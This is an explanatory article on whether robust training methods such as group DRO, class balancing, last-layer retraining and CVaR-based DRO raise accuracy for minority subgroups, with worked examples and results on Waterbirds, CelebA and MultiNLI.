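# Does robust training improve accuracy for minority subgroups?

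## What do robust training and minority subgroup mean?

Robust training refers to methods that aim to keep a machine learning model working when something is wrong with its data. The problem can be random noise, corrupted labels, a deliberate attack or a shift in the distribution of the data, and it can affect either the training examples or the inputs the model receives later (Vidal and Ferry, 2026, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*). A minority subgroup is a part of the data with few training examples, such as speakers with an uncommon accent or patients with a rare disease. Models that do well on average often do badly on such subgroups. Whether robust training helps them depends on the kind of robustness, because some methods give badly predicted examples more influence and others give them less.

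### Average loss and the small group

Training starts from a loss function, which gives every prediction a number: close to zero for a confident right answer, larger for a wrong one. Standard training looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

minimise over θ: (1/n) × Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its correct label and ℓ the loss. Statisticians call an expected loss a risk, hence the name empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

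If a training set has 90 examples from a majority and 10 from a minority, and a model has a loss of 0.1 on each majority example and 0.9 on each minority example, its average loss is (90 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9) / 100 = 0.18. Someone who saw only this average might think the model does nearly as well overall as it does on the majority, even though its loss on the minority is nine times its loss on the majority.

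Averaging can also lead training to select the model that is worse for the minority. Suppose a second model has a loss of 0.2 on the majority and 0.3 on the minority. It cuts the minority's loss by two thirds, but its average loss is higher, at 0.21, so ERM keeps the first model. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, write the average loss as a sum of group losses, each multiplied by the group's share of the data. The same shares multiply each group's effect on the parameters during training. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, lowering the majority's loss by 0.01 reduces the average as much as lowering the minority's by 0.09. The minority still influences training, and it accounts for half of the first model's average loss. But ERM rejects a change that helps the minority if it raises the majority's loss per example by more than a ninth of the minority's improvement.

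That requires the two groups to need different things from the model. Wang and colleagues studied such a case, the automated scoring of school science tests. About 3.76% of English language learners' answers were high-scoring, and these made up less than 1% of all answers. Even at equal scores, a simple classifier could tell learners' answers from other pupils' fairly well, which suggests that the groups wrote differently about the same science. A scoring model that learns what a good answer looks like from the majority then tends to score learners' good answers too low.

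The problem can grow over time. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) simulated a service that retrains on its own users' data and loses users who get poor results. Two groups began with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy. By chance, one group became slightly smaller. ERM then improved the larger group's results and worsened the smaller group's, and after 500 rounds almost no users from the smaller group remained in the data.

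### Core and spurious features

Models often fail on small groups because they have learned a shortcut that works for nearly everyone else. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made by combining photographs of birds with new backgrounds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so the model can use the background as a shortcut. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

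The bird's appearance is a core feature, a property that determines the label in every setting. The background is a spurious feature, which correlates with the label in most of the training data but does not determine it. A model that relies on the background classifies most of the images correctly, and errors on 56 images barely change its average accuracy. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) point out in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* that such errors become substantial once the exceptions make up a larger part of the data.

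Sagawa and colleagues measured ERM's average test accuracy and its worst-group accuracy, meaning the accuracy on whichever subgroup the model does worst on, for Waterbirds and two other datasets. In CelebA, the model recognises blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and gender is the spurious feature. In MultiNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and words such as "never" tend to appear with contradictions. Worst-group accuracy was 60.0% on Waterbirds, compared with an average of 97.3%; 41.1% on CelebA, compared with 94.8%; and 65.7% on MultiNLI, compared with 82.5%.

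These models were at least 99.9% accurate on the training data, even for the worst group. The networks were large enough to fit every example, so ERM did not have to trade one group's training loss against another's, and the models failed on the minority only when given new examples. When the researchers added a strong penalty on large parameters, the image models could no longer fit every example, and the trade-off returned. ERM's worst-group training accuracy dropped to 35.7% on Waterbirds and 40.4% on CelebA, while average training accuracy stayed above 95%. An ERM model can therefore fit a minority's training examples but fail on new ones, or fail even on the training examples, and a remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

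### Three families of robust training

Outlier-robust training guards against bad training examples. It commonly assumes that a fraction ε of the data is contaminated, which Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, write as follows:

observed distribution = (1 − ε) × clean distribution + ε × outlier distribution

The outliers can come from any distribution, and they may be mislabelled, corrupted or planted by an attacker. The method tries to identify them, usually by their high loss, and then ignores them or reduces their weight.

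Adversarial training guards against altered test inputs. A change to an image too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify it, and ERM often produces networks with this weakness. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attack inside the training objective:

minimise over θ: average over examples of [ max over δ in S of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ]

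For each example, the inner step searches a set S of permitted changes for the change δ that raises the loss most. S might, for instance, contain only changes that move no pixel by more than a small amount. The outer step then adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss on the changed inputs. Because this average is over examples, a minority with 10% of the data still has 10% of the weight.

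Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) guards against changes in the mix of data. In the running example, the model's average loss rises from 0.18 to 0.50 if half of its users belong to the minority, even though the model and each group's loss stay the same. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gives a bound on this rise that depends on how much the groups' shares change and how far apart their losses are. If the losses were equal, changing the mix would not affect the average.

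DRO prepares for such changes by considering a whole set of distributions, which Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call the ambiguity set. Training minimises the loss on the worst distribution in it:

minimise over θ: max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

𝒬 is the ambiguity set, and E_Q is the average loss on examples drawn from the distribution Q. If 𝒬 contains only the training distribution, the formula reduces to ERM. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a very broad 𝒬 may lead to a model optimized for distributions that will never occur in practice. Their method, group DRO, limits 𝒬 to mixtures of known groups.

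The families overlap because adversarial training is a special case of DRO when the Wasserstein distance defines the ambiguity set, a connection that *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) notes. This distance measures how far examples must move to turn one distribution into another. The forms of DRO that matter most for minorities change the weight of each example and leave the inputs unchanged.

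### Opposite treatment of high losses

Outlier-robust training and DRO take opposite approaches to how much an example counts. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces the difference to timing. Outliers contaminate the data before training, so the statistician can be somewhat optimistic and search for a clean distribution behind the contaminated one. This is a min-min problem, in which both the parameters and the distribution are chosen to make the loss small. DRO deals with a change that comes after training, when it is too late to correct the model, so it assumes the worst and solves a min-max problem.

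Kim and colleagues consider a set of reweightings of the data, with a cap on how much any example can count. They show that choosing the reweighting with the highest loss shifts weight towards high-loss examples, while choosing the one with the lowest loss shifts weight away from them.

In the running example, the ten minority examples have the highest losses, so both methods act on them first. A method that treats the highest-loss examples as suspect will flag them, whereas DRO will give them more weight. But ten mislabelled majority examples could also have a loss of 0.9, and DRO would give them more weight too. Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, argue that without assumptions about the true distribution there is no way to tell a planted outlier from a genuine example. Removing outliers is possible only if we assume that the clean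 distribution would not produce such points. This assumption is risky for minorities, because a small group that differs from the rest can easily look like points the clean distribution would not produce.

### Which subgroup?

Researchers use "subgroup" to mean different things. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) distinguish subgroups that share an attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, from those that share a label, such as all patients with a rare diagnosis, and those that share both, such as waterbirds on land. The smallest group in CelebA, blond men, is defined by both label and attribute and makes up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. A method that recognises blond hair better in these images improves accuracy for blond men, but not necessarily for men as a whole.

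Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, and found that gains in worst-group accuracy depended on the kind of imbalance. When no attribute labels were available, existing algorithms consistently beat ERM if the main problem was a spurious feature or a rare class. They improved little on ERM if the main problem was a rare attribute, and not at all if the test data contained attributes missing from training. For example, one method trains the network normally and then retrains its final classifying layer on balanced data. On CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset where both classes and attributes are unbalanced, this method raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.6%. On MIMIC-CXR, another chest X-ray dataset, where the imbalance lies in the attributes, worst-group accuracy fell from 68.6% to 68.1%.

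Even when the goal is to improve accuracy for a demographic group, that group may be the wrong one to use in training. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones et al., 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex. Rebalancing the sexes in the training data did not help. Later work found that chest drains and ECG wires appeared at different rates in men's and women's images, and the model was using them as signs of disease. On test data balanced for these objects, accuracy was equal for both sexes.

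Alloula and colleagues recreated this pattern in four datasets, with one attribute standing in for sex and another for the medical equipment. They trained models with group DRO and with a method that samples all groups equally often, and averaged the results. Accuracy on the worse-off "sex" group was 70.5% under ERM and 69.4% when training used the "sex" groups, a difference well within the variation between runs. It was 77.9% when training used combinations of label and "equipment". Reweighting these combinations weakens the link between equipment and disease, which reweighting the sexes leaves unchanged.

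All of this assumes we know which subgroups to look at. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) gives the example of a pandemic, where a model tuned for the groups that matter early on could fail on groups that emerge later.

### Worst-group accuracy and the gap

Studies of minority performance mostly report two numbers, which Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) define in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* as the performance on the worst subgroup and the largest difference in performance between any two subgroups. The second number, the gap, can be misleading. Suppose a model is right on 95% of majority cases and 70% of minority cases, a gap of 25 points. If a change in training lowers majority accuracy to 85% and leaves minority accuracy at 70%, the gap shrinks to 15 points even though neither group has gained. If the change instead raised accuracy to 98%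 and 72%, both groups would gain, but the gap would grow to 26 points. A narrower gap is therefore evidence of a gain for the minority only if the minority's own accuracy has risen.

Worst-group accuracy and the gap often improve together. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) reports that models with higher accuracy on group-balanced test data also tended to have higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller gap. Neither measures how often each group receives a positive prediction, which fairness criteria such as demographic parity compare.

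A model can also have high worst-group accuracy but low precision, the share of its predictions of a class that are correct. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. For example, among 100 ill and 900 healthy patients, one model might detect 60 of the ill and wrongly flag 45 of the healthy. Its worst-group accuracy is 60%, and 57% of the patients it flags are ill. A second model might detect 80 of the ill and wrongly flag 180 of the healthy. Its worst-group accuracy is 80%, but only 31% of the patients it flags are ill.

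## How much does training on the worst-performing group help it?

Group DRO can raise worst-group accuracy by tens of percentage points on the standard test datasets, but usually only if training stops short of fitting every example. On two of the three datasets in the original experiments, showing the model each group equally often achieved most of the gain.

The method replaces ERM's average over examples with the loss of whichever group does worst:

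minimise over θ: max over g of E_g[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

E_g is the average loss on the training examples from group g. In the running example, ERM kept the first model, whose losses were 0.1 and 0.9. Group DRO keeps the second, whose losses were 0.2 and 0.3, because its worst-group loss is lower. Group sizes don't affect this choice.

Training on the worst-performing group is the same as training for the worst mixture of the groups. A mixture's loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and the worst mixture is therefore the worst group alone.

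### One weight for each group

The obvious way to train such a model is to find the worst group at every step and train only on that. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. Theirs shifts attention between groups more gradually. It keeps a weight for each group, and the weights start out equal and always add up to one. Each step of training then goes as follows:

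1. Pick a group at random, with every group equally likely, and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss ℓ on the example, and multiply the group's weight by exp(η × ℓ), where η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose η is 1, the majority's loss is 0.1 and the minority's is 0.9. After one draw from each group, the majority's weight has grown by a factor of 1.11 and the minority's by a factor of 2.46. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.31 and 0.69. If the losses stayed the same, five draws from each group would bring the minority's weight to 0.98. In practice, the minority's loss falls as the model trains on that group, so its weight grows more slowly. If the majority's loss becomes larger than the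 minority's, weight shifts back to the majority.

The bookkeeping adds less than 5% to the running time. Sagawa and colleagues proved that when the loss is convex (roughly, when it has only one valley), the algorithm approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the evidence for them is experimental.

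Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses the model to minimize the loss and the other chooses the group weights to maximize it. Their algorithms sample each group in proportion to its current weight, so they spend more steps on the groups that do badly. This improves the guaranteed convergence rate by a factor of about the square root of the number of groups, which is a small difference with four groups but matters with dozens. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the faster of their two by more than a constant factor.

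### A model that fits everything has nothing left to improve

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They formed one group for each combination of label and spurious feature, which gives four groups in each image dataset and six in MultiNLI. The smallest groups are the 56 waterbirds on land, the 1,387 blond men in CelebA, and 1,521 of MultiNLI's 206,175 sentence pairs, each about 1% of its training set. In those 1,521 pairs, the second sentence follows from the first despite containing a negation word. The models were ResNet-50, a standard image network, and BERT, a language model, both pretrained on other data.

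The researchers compared ERM and group DRO under three training regimes. One used default settings and trained until the model fitted the data. Another added a strong penalty on large parameters, and the last stopped training after a small number of passes through the data. The worst-group test accuracies, in percent, were:

| Training regime | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
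| Default | ERM | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Default | Group DRO | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | ERM | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Strong penalty | Group DRO | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | ERM | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

With default settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI, because these networks can fit every training example. If a model has a loss of 0.001 on each example, its average loss and worst-group loss are both 0.001, so ERM already achieves nearly everything that group DRO's objective requires. The group weights also make little difference, because they multiply updates that are almost zero. A network can reach this point by using the background for most of the birds and memorising the 56 exceptions, and its loss under either objective is then about as low as that of a network that recognises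 the birds themselves.

Waterbirds is a partial exception. Group DRO scored 17 points higher there under default settings, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly. Many different networks fit the same training data, and the group weights can affect which one training produces, even if all of them have the same objective value at the end.

A strong penalty or early stopping keeps the network from fitting all the training data. ERM then fits the smallest group poorly, as its low training accuracy on that group showed. Group DRO prevents this because a poorly fitted group would become the worst-performing one and gain weight. With the strong penalty, group DRO's worst-group training accuracy was 97.5% on Waterbirds and 93.4% on CelebA, and most of that accuracy carried over to new images. The penalty had to be 10,000 times the default on Waterbirds and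 1,000 times the default on CelebA. On MultiNLI, a larger penalty did not help, but early stopping did.

The table can make group DRO look better than it is. On CelebA with early stopping, it scored 88.3% against ERM's 25.0%, a difference of 63 points. But early stopping hurts ERM, which learns the majority first and at that stage still misclassifies most of the smallest group's training images. ERM's default settings give 41.1%, so anyone who cared about the minority would use those instead. Against this better baseline, the gain is 47 points. The same change of baseline reduces the gain on Waterbirds from 79 points to 26 and leaves it at about 12 on MultiNLI.

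Sagawa and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which they tuned each method separately and chose the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA, and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points, respectively. The worst-group gains of 28, 41 and 11 points are the best summary of group DRO's effect in the original experiments.

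Part of the Waterbirds result comes from a correction for group size. Small groups lose more accuracy between training and test. With the strong penalty, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group in Waterbirds and 1.0 for the largest. The researchers therefore added C/√n to each group's loss during training, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 images but only 0.03 for a group of 3,500, so the smaller group receives more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. With C = 4, the correction was too strong, and the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

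### Worst-case training as a search for weights

Group DRO differs from ERM in giving small groups more weight and in setting the weights according to the groups' losses. If the extra weight on small groups accounts for the gains, giving every group the same fixed weight would be a much simpler way to achieve them.

*Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021) proved that the best model group DRO can find is also a stationary point of the average loss under some weighting of the groups. If ERM started from this model, on a dataset that contained the groups in those proportions, it would leave the model unchanged. When there are two groups and the best model has equal losses on both, no small change to it can help both groups. The gradients of the two losses, which point in the direction of steepest increase, must therefore point in opposite directions, so some weighted average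 of them is zero. The result holds for any number of groups and, under some further conditions, for infinite sets of distributions.

A model with a single parameter w illustrates this. Let the majority's loss be w² and the minority's (w − 1)² + 0.5, where the 0.5 is error that no value of w can remove. With 90% of the data from the majority, ERM gives w = 0.1, with losses of 0.01 for the majority and 1.31 for the minority. Weighting the groups equally gives w = 0.5, with losses of 0.25 and 0.75. Group DRO gives w = 0.75, where both losses are 0.56. ERM would also give w = 0.75 if the minority made up 75% of the data.

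For convex losses, group DRO and ERM with the right weights have the same solution. This is not guaranteed for neural networks, because a stationary point of the weighted loss need not be a minimum. Sagawa and colleagues constructed a two-point example where group DRO's solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every weighting of ERM leads to a loss of 1.0. But Słowik and Bottou point out that the usual group DRO algorithms also work by reweighting, so those algorithms cannot find such solutions either. They conclude that running an efficient DRO algorithm is not substantially different in practice from running ERM on a well-chosen mixture.

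On this view, group DRO helps by finding the right weights, which nobody knows in advance. Its advantage over equal weights should then be largest where equal weights are far from the right ones. Experiments by Sagawa and colleagues fit this well. They trained a third set of models by sampling every group equally often, with the same search for good settings. These models reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, achieving nearly nine tenths of group DRO's gain over ERM on both datasets. On MultiNLI they reached only 64.8%, slightly worse than ERM and 13 points worse than group DRO. Equal sampling gives small groups more weight even when they are not difficult, and on MultiNLI it seems to have emphasized the smallest group too much, at the expense of the others.

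The one-parameter example also shows how a worst-case objective can go wrong. Part of the minority's loss is unavoidable, but group DRO still raises the majority's loss until the two are equal. If the unavoidable part were 1 instead of 0.5, group DRO would give w = 1, the same result as training on the minority alone. Słowik and Bottou give the example of images from a bad camera, where small gains for that group could make the model much worse for every other group. They propose subtracting a constant from each group's loss before comparing the groups. A natural choice is the lowest loss that the same kind of model can reach when trained for that group alone. In the example, these constants are 0 for the majority and 0.5 for the minority, and the solution moves back to w = 0.5.

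They therefore recommend first training a separate model for each group. If these models are not good enough, DRO cannot help, because a single model for everyone will not beat them. The developer should then look for better data or a better model. Soma and colleagues offer another safeguard for when there are many groups and a few may be hopeless, which is to cap the weight that any one group can receive. With ten groups and a cap of one half, training has to give weight to at least the two worst.

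Even when the worst-case objective works as intended, it may reduce accuracy for the majority. In an illustration by Słowik and Bottou, training a linear classifier with DRO instead of ERM raised its accuracy on the minority from 58% to 82% but lowered its accuracy on the majority from 97% to 83%. The loss in average accuracy was much smaller in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with neural networks, probably because a large network can learn the core feature well enough to classify all groups accurately.

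### Balancing that wears off

There are three common ways to balance a dataset. Subsetting discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. Upsampling keeps all the data but draws from the smaller groups more often. Upweighting multiplies the loss on examples from the smaller groups. The last two have the same effect on average, and with unlimited data all three should lead to the same model.

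LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that balancing methods behave very differently on real data. They balanced classes, such as blond and not blond, rather than the smaller groups within them, so nobody needs to label the spurious feature. They used CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments, where the model has to recognise toxic online comments. The spurious feature in CivilComments is whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion or a sex. On CelebA and CivilComments, upsampling and upweighting worked early in training, but worst-group accuracy then collapsed until it was no better than without balancing.

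LaBonte and colleagues believe the cause is overfitting to the small group within the small class. CelebA has 5.7 times as many images of non-blond people as of blond people. Balancing the classes makes the model see each image of a blond man 5.7 times as often as each image of a non-blond person, and over a long training run it memorises the images of blond men. They trained for about three times as long on CelebA as is usual, so the collapse is more severe than most users would see, and stopping at the right moment seemed to prevent it. Memorisation also made group DRO ineffective under default settings, because extra weight on a small group stops helping once the model has memorised the group.

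Worst-group accuracy also falls during training when the groups themselves are balanced. *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a thesis from the same research group, reports that it fell sharply on CelebA and CivilComments, whether groups were upsampled or upweighted. On MultiNLI it fell with upweighting.

Subsetting avoids the repetition but discards data, and whether it helps depends on which classes contain the small groups. In CelebA, the only small group, blond men, is in the smaller class. Discarding images of people who are not blond keeps every blond man and increases their share of the data. Waterbirds also has a small group in its larger class, landbirds on water. Cutting the number of landbirds to less than a third removed most of this group, and worst-group accuracy fell.

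LaBonte and colleagues therefore tried a compromise in which they discarded only part of the larger class, then drew from both classes equally often. When they cut the larger class to two or three times the size of the smaller one, this was the best class-balancing method on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%). On CelebA, plain subsetting was better, at 74.1%.

The choice of balancing method also determines whether larger models help. With suitable balancing, they did better on minorities, although one might expect them to do worse because memorisation is the problem. Zhang reports that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 69.2% to 81.1% as the network grew from 3.4 million to 88 million parameters. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, larger models did no better or did worse.

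### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network classifier has many layers that turn the input into a list of features, and a last layer that combines the features into a prediction. A network trained with ERM on Waterbirds may have learned features for both the bird and the background, with a last layer that relies too much on the background. If so, only the last layer needs to be retrained. Deep feature reweighting freezes the earlier layers and trains a new last layer on a small set of examples in which all groups are equally common. This takes little computing power and requires group labels only for the small set, whereas group DRO requires them for all the training data.

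Last-layer retraining works about as well as group DRO on the standard datasets. Earlier studies had found that it improved worst-group accuracy even when the new examples were as unbalanced as the original ones, but the reason was unclear. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) first tested the idea that ERM squeezes the features of all training examples in a class together around the majority, and that retraining on new examples undoes this. Measurements on four datasets did not support the idea, because the features did not collapse in this way during a normal training run.

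They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the retraining, while keeping the total amount of data constant. Retraining clearly improved on ERM only when the new examples were better balanced than the original ones. A network with a retrained last layer had nearly the same worst-group accuracy as a network trained with ERM from the start on data with the same balance. The earlier studies had unintentionally balanced their new examples. Some had balanced the classes or given more weight to examples the model got wrong, and on Waterbirds they had used the validation set, which has a more even mix of groups than the training set.

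Last-layer retraining is therefore a way to rebalance with little compute. On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, as it did with other forms of balancing. Hill and colleagues attribute this to a finding from earlier work that the best mix for MultiNLI gives the majority groups more than an equal share. That would also explain why, in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on MultiNLI, equal sampling failed while group DRO, which can weight groups unequally, did well.

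Retraining also helps the worst group more when it uses examples the network has not seen, at least if the smallest group is very small. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, trained the last layer of the same frozen network on balanced data from either the training set or the validation set. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with training data and 92.5% with validation data. On CelebA, where the smallest group has 1,387 training images compared with 56 in Waterbirds, the figures were 87.6% and 89.4%. The gap on Waterbirds may be this large because they had trained the network with their own method. Other researchers report about 90% for retraining an ERM network on Waterbirds training data.

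### The methods side by side in 2026

*ProME* also compares the main methods on three datasets. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 55.6 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 87.6 | 84.3 | 72.0 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 |

All three remedies beat ERM by a wide margin, and the differences between them are small. Equal sampling is a few points behind on the image datasets and slightly ahead on CivilComments, though by no more than the variation between runs. (CivilComments has 16 groups in this comparison and four in LaBonte and colleagues' experiments, so the accuracies from the two studies are not comparable.)

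*ProME* takes its figures for existing methods from the papers that introduced or tested them. Its group DRO results for Waterbirds and CelebA, for example, come from Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 paper. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) also copies its group DRO figures from earlier papers. Researchers tuned the original methods in different ways, so a difference of two or three points between rows means little.

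Newer measurements of worst-group accuracy are mostly a little lower. In *BiasFlow* (2026), group DRO reaches 88.8% on Waterbirds, and balanced last-layer retraining reaches 79% to 84% on CelebA with a smaller network, a ResNet-18. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) reports 89.9% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA for group DRO. In the same paper, average accuracy on CelebA is 95.5% for ERM, 93.9% for group DRO and 91.3% for last-layer retraining. The two methods are about equally accurate for blond men, but retraining lowers accuracy more for everyone else.

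Even the smallest groups in these datasets have dozens or hundreds of examples. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO and last-layer retraining with far fewer. Most of their datasets had 800 training images, with eight from each minority group, and 200 validation images, with two from each. Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions mostly did better than both. The most reliable of these adds altered copies of images to the training data to break the link between the label and the spurious feature.

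Group DRO needs early stopping or a strong penalty, and researchers usually choose the settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Delzer and Bender found that this choice was unreliable when a group had only two validation images, because the group's accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Someone with very little minority data may therefore be unable to tell which version of group DRO works.

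### When the minority group itself changes

Group DRO handles changes in group proportions, but it assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* that this assumption often fails, because populations change over time and a finite sample may not represent its group. The risk is greatest for small groups. For example, the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set cannot include every species in every pose, and giving them more weight adds no variety.

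Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested models on data in which the smallest group differed between training and test. In CelebA, they trained on blond men without glasses and tested on blond men with glasses. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test. They also used ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is the spurious feature, and rotated the test images of one small group by 90 degrees. The other groups stayed as they were.

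On CelebA, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8%. Last-layer retraining, which used training data here, fell from 80.7% to 50.3%. A third method scored highest on the original test, at 91.0%, but fell to 56.3%. Average accuracy hardly changed because blond men make up less than 1% of the data. For group DRO, it went from 92.6% to 92.4%. As with ERM, someone who looked only at the average would have missed the failure.

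The result was much milder on Waterbirds, where changing the species lowered group DRO's accuracy by only 2.4 points, from 94.1% to 91.7%. The 94.1% is its score on the original test after mislabelled birds were corrected. Before the correction it scored 90.6%, so it seemed to improve when the species changed. Success on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence of how well a method will perform when the minority changes in some other way.

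The CelebA drop may not come entirely from the change between training and test. Hair colour could be harder to judge in the photographs with glasses whatever the training data, and the main comparison includes neither ERM on the changed test nor a model trained on blond men with glasses. But at least part of the loss is avoidable, because Jo and colleagues' own method did considerably better. It adds a second worst case inside each group:

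minimise over θ: max over q of Σ q_g × E_g[ max over z′ of ℓ(θ; z′, y) ]

The weights q_g work as in group DRO. The new inner step starts from the network's features z for an example and looks for nearby features z′ with a higher loss. This resembles adversarial training, except that it alters the network's internal features instead of the image. The maximum distance is ε/√n, where n is the group's size and ε is a tunable constant, so features in a group of 56 can move about eight times as far as those in a group of 3,500. Konti and colleagues propose a similar method that alters the inputs.

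The worst-group accuracies on the original and changed tests, in percent, were:

| Method | CelebA, original | CelebA, changed | ColoredMNIST, original | ColoredMNIST, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | 80.7 | 50.3 | 59.8 | 28.0 |
| Group DRO | 89.3 | 59.8 | 73.1 | 65.9 |
| Jo and colleagues | 90.4 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 71.8 |

On ColoredMNIST, the new method lost less than two points of accuracy when the digits were rotated. On CelebA, it recovered 12 of the 30 points that group DRO had lost, but accuracy for blond men with glasses was still 18 points lower than for the blond men in the original test.

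## Can a minority be protected when nobody has labelled it?

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, and developers often have none. A speech recognition service might not ask its users about their accents. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) note in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* that US lenders generally aren't allowed to ask applicants about race or sex. Training can still help an unlabelled minority, because a model's losses and errors partly indicate whom it serves badly. On the standard image datasets, methods that use these clues achieve most of group DRO's gain. But most of them need a small set of examples with group labels to choose their settings, and without it the gain can disappear.

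### A worst case over every reweighting

Group DRO's ambiguity set contains only mixtures of known groups. Without labels, developers can use a larger set that contains every reweighting of the training examples up to some limit. If the limit is loose enough, one of these reweightings puts all the weight on the minority, whoever its members are, so a model with a low loss under every reweighting must have a low loss on the minority.

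One possible limit is to cap each example's weight at 1/α times its normal value, where α is the smallest group's share of the data. With α = 10%, the worst case is that the 10% of examples with the highest losses each count ten times and the rest not at all. The resulting loss is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. In the running example, the ten minority examples are the 10% with the highest losses, so CVaR at 10% equals the minority's loss of 0.9. CVaR at 20% would also include ten majority examples and be only 0.5.

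The chi-squared version limits the overall amount of reweighting. Let w be the factor by which a reweighting Q multiplies an example's normal weight. The chi-squared divergence between Q and the training distribution P is the average squared change:

D(Q, P) = E_P[(w − 1)²]

The ambiguity set, called a divergence ball, contains every Q with a divergence of at most r, the ball's radius. Hashimoto and colleagues use a radius of (1/α − 1)², which is 81 for a group with 10% of the data. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) and *Contextures* (2025) define the divergence as half this average, so the same ball has a radius of 40.5 under that definition.

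Both versions put a ceiling on the loss of every group with a share of at least α. To see why, take any such group. Its average loss is the loss under a reweighting that multiplies its members' weights by at most 1/α and gives everyone else zero. CVaR's cap permits this reweighting, and CVaR is the highest loss that the cap permits, so it can't be lower than the group's loss. The chi-squared ball contains all the reweightings that the cap permits. If w lies between 0 and 1/α, then w − 1 lies between −1 and 1/α − 1, and its square is at most (1/α − 1)² as long as α is no more than one half. Therefore:

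worst group's loss ≤ CVaR ≤ chi-squared loss

Training that lowers either quantity lowers an upper bound on every group's loss, and developers only need to know the rough size of the smallest group.

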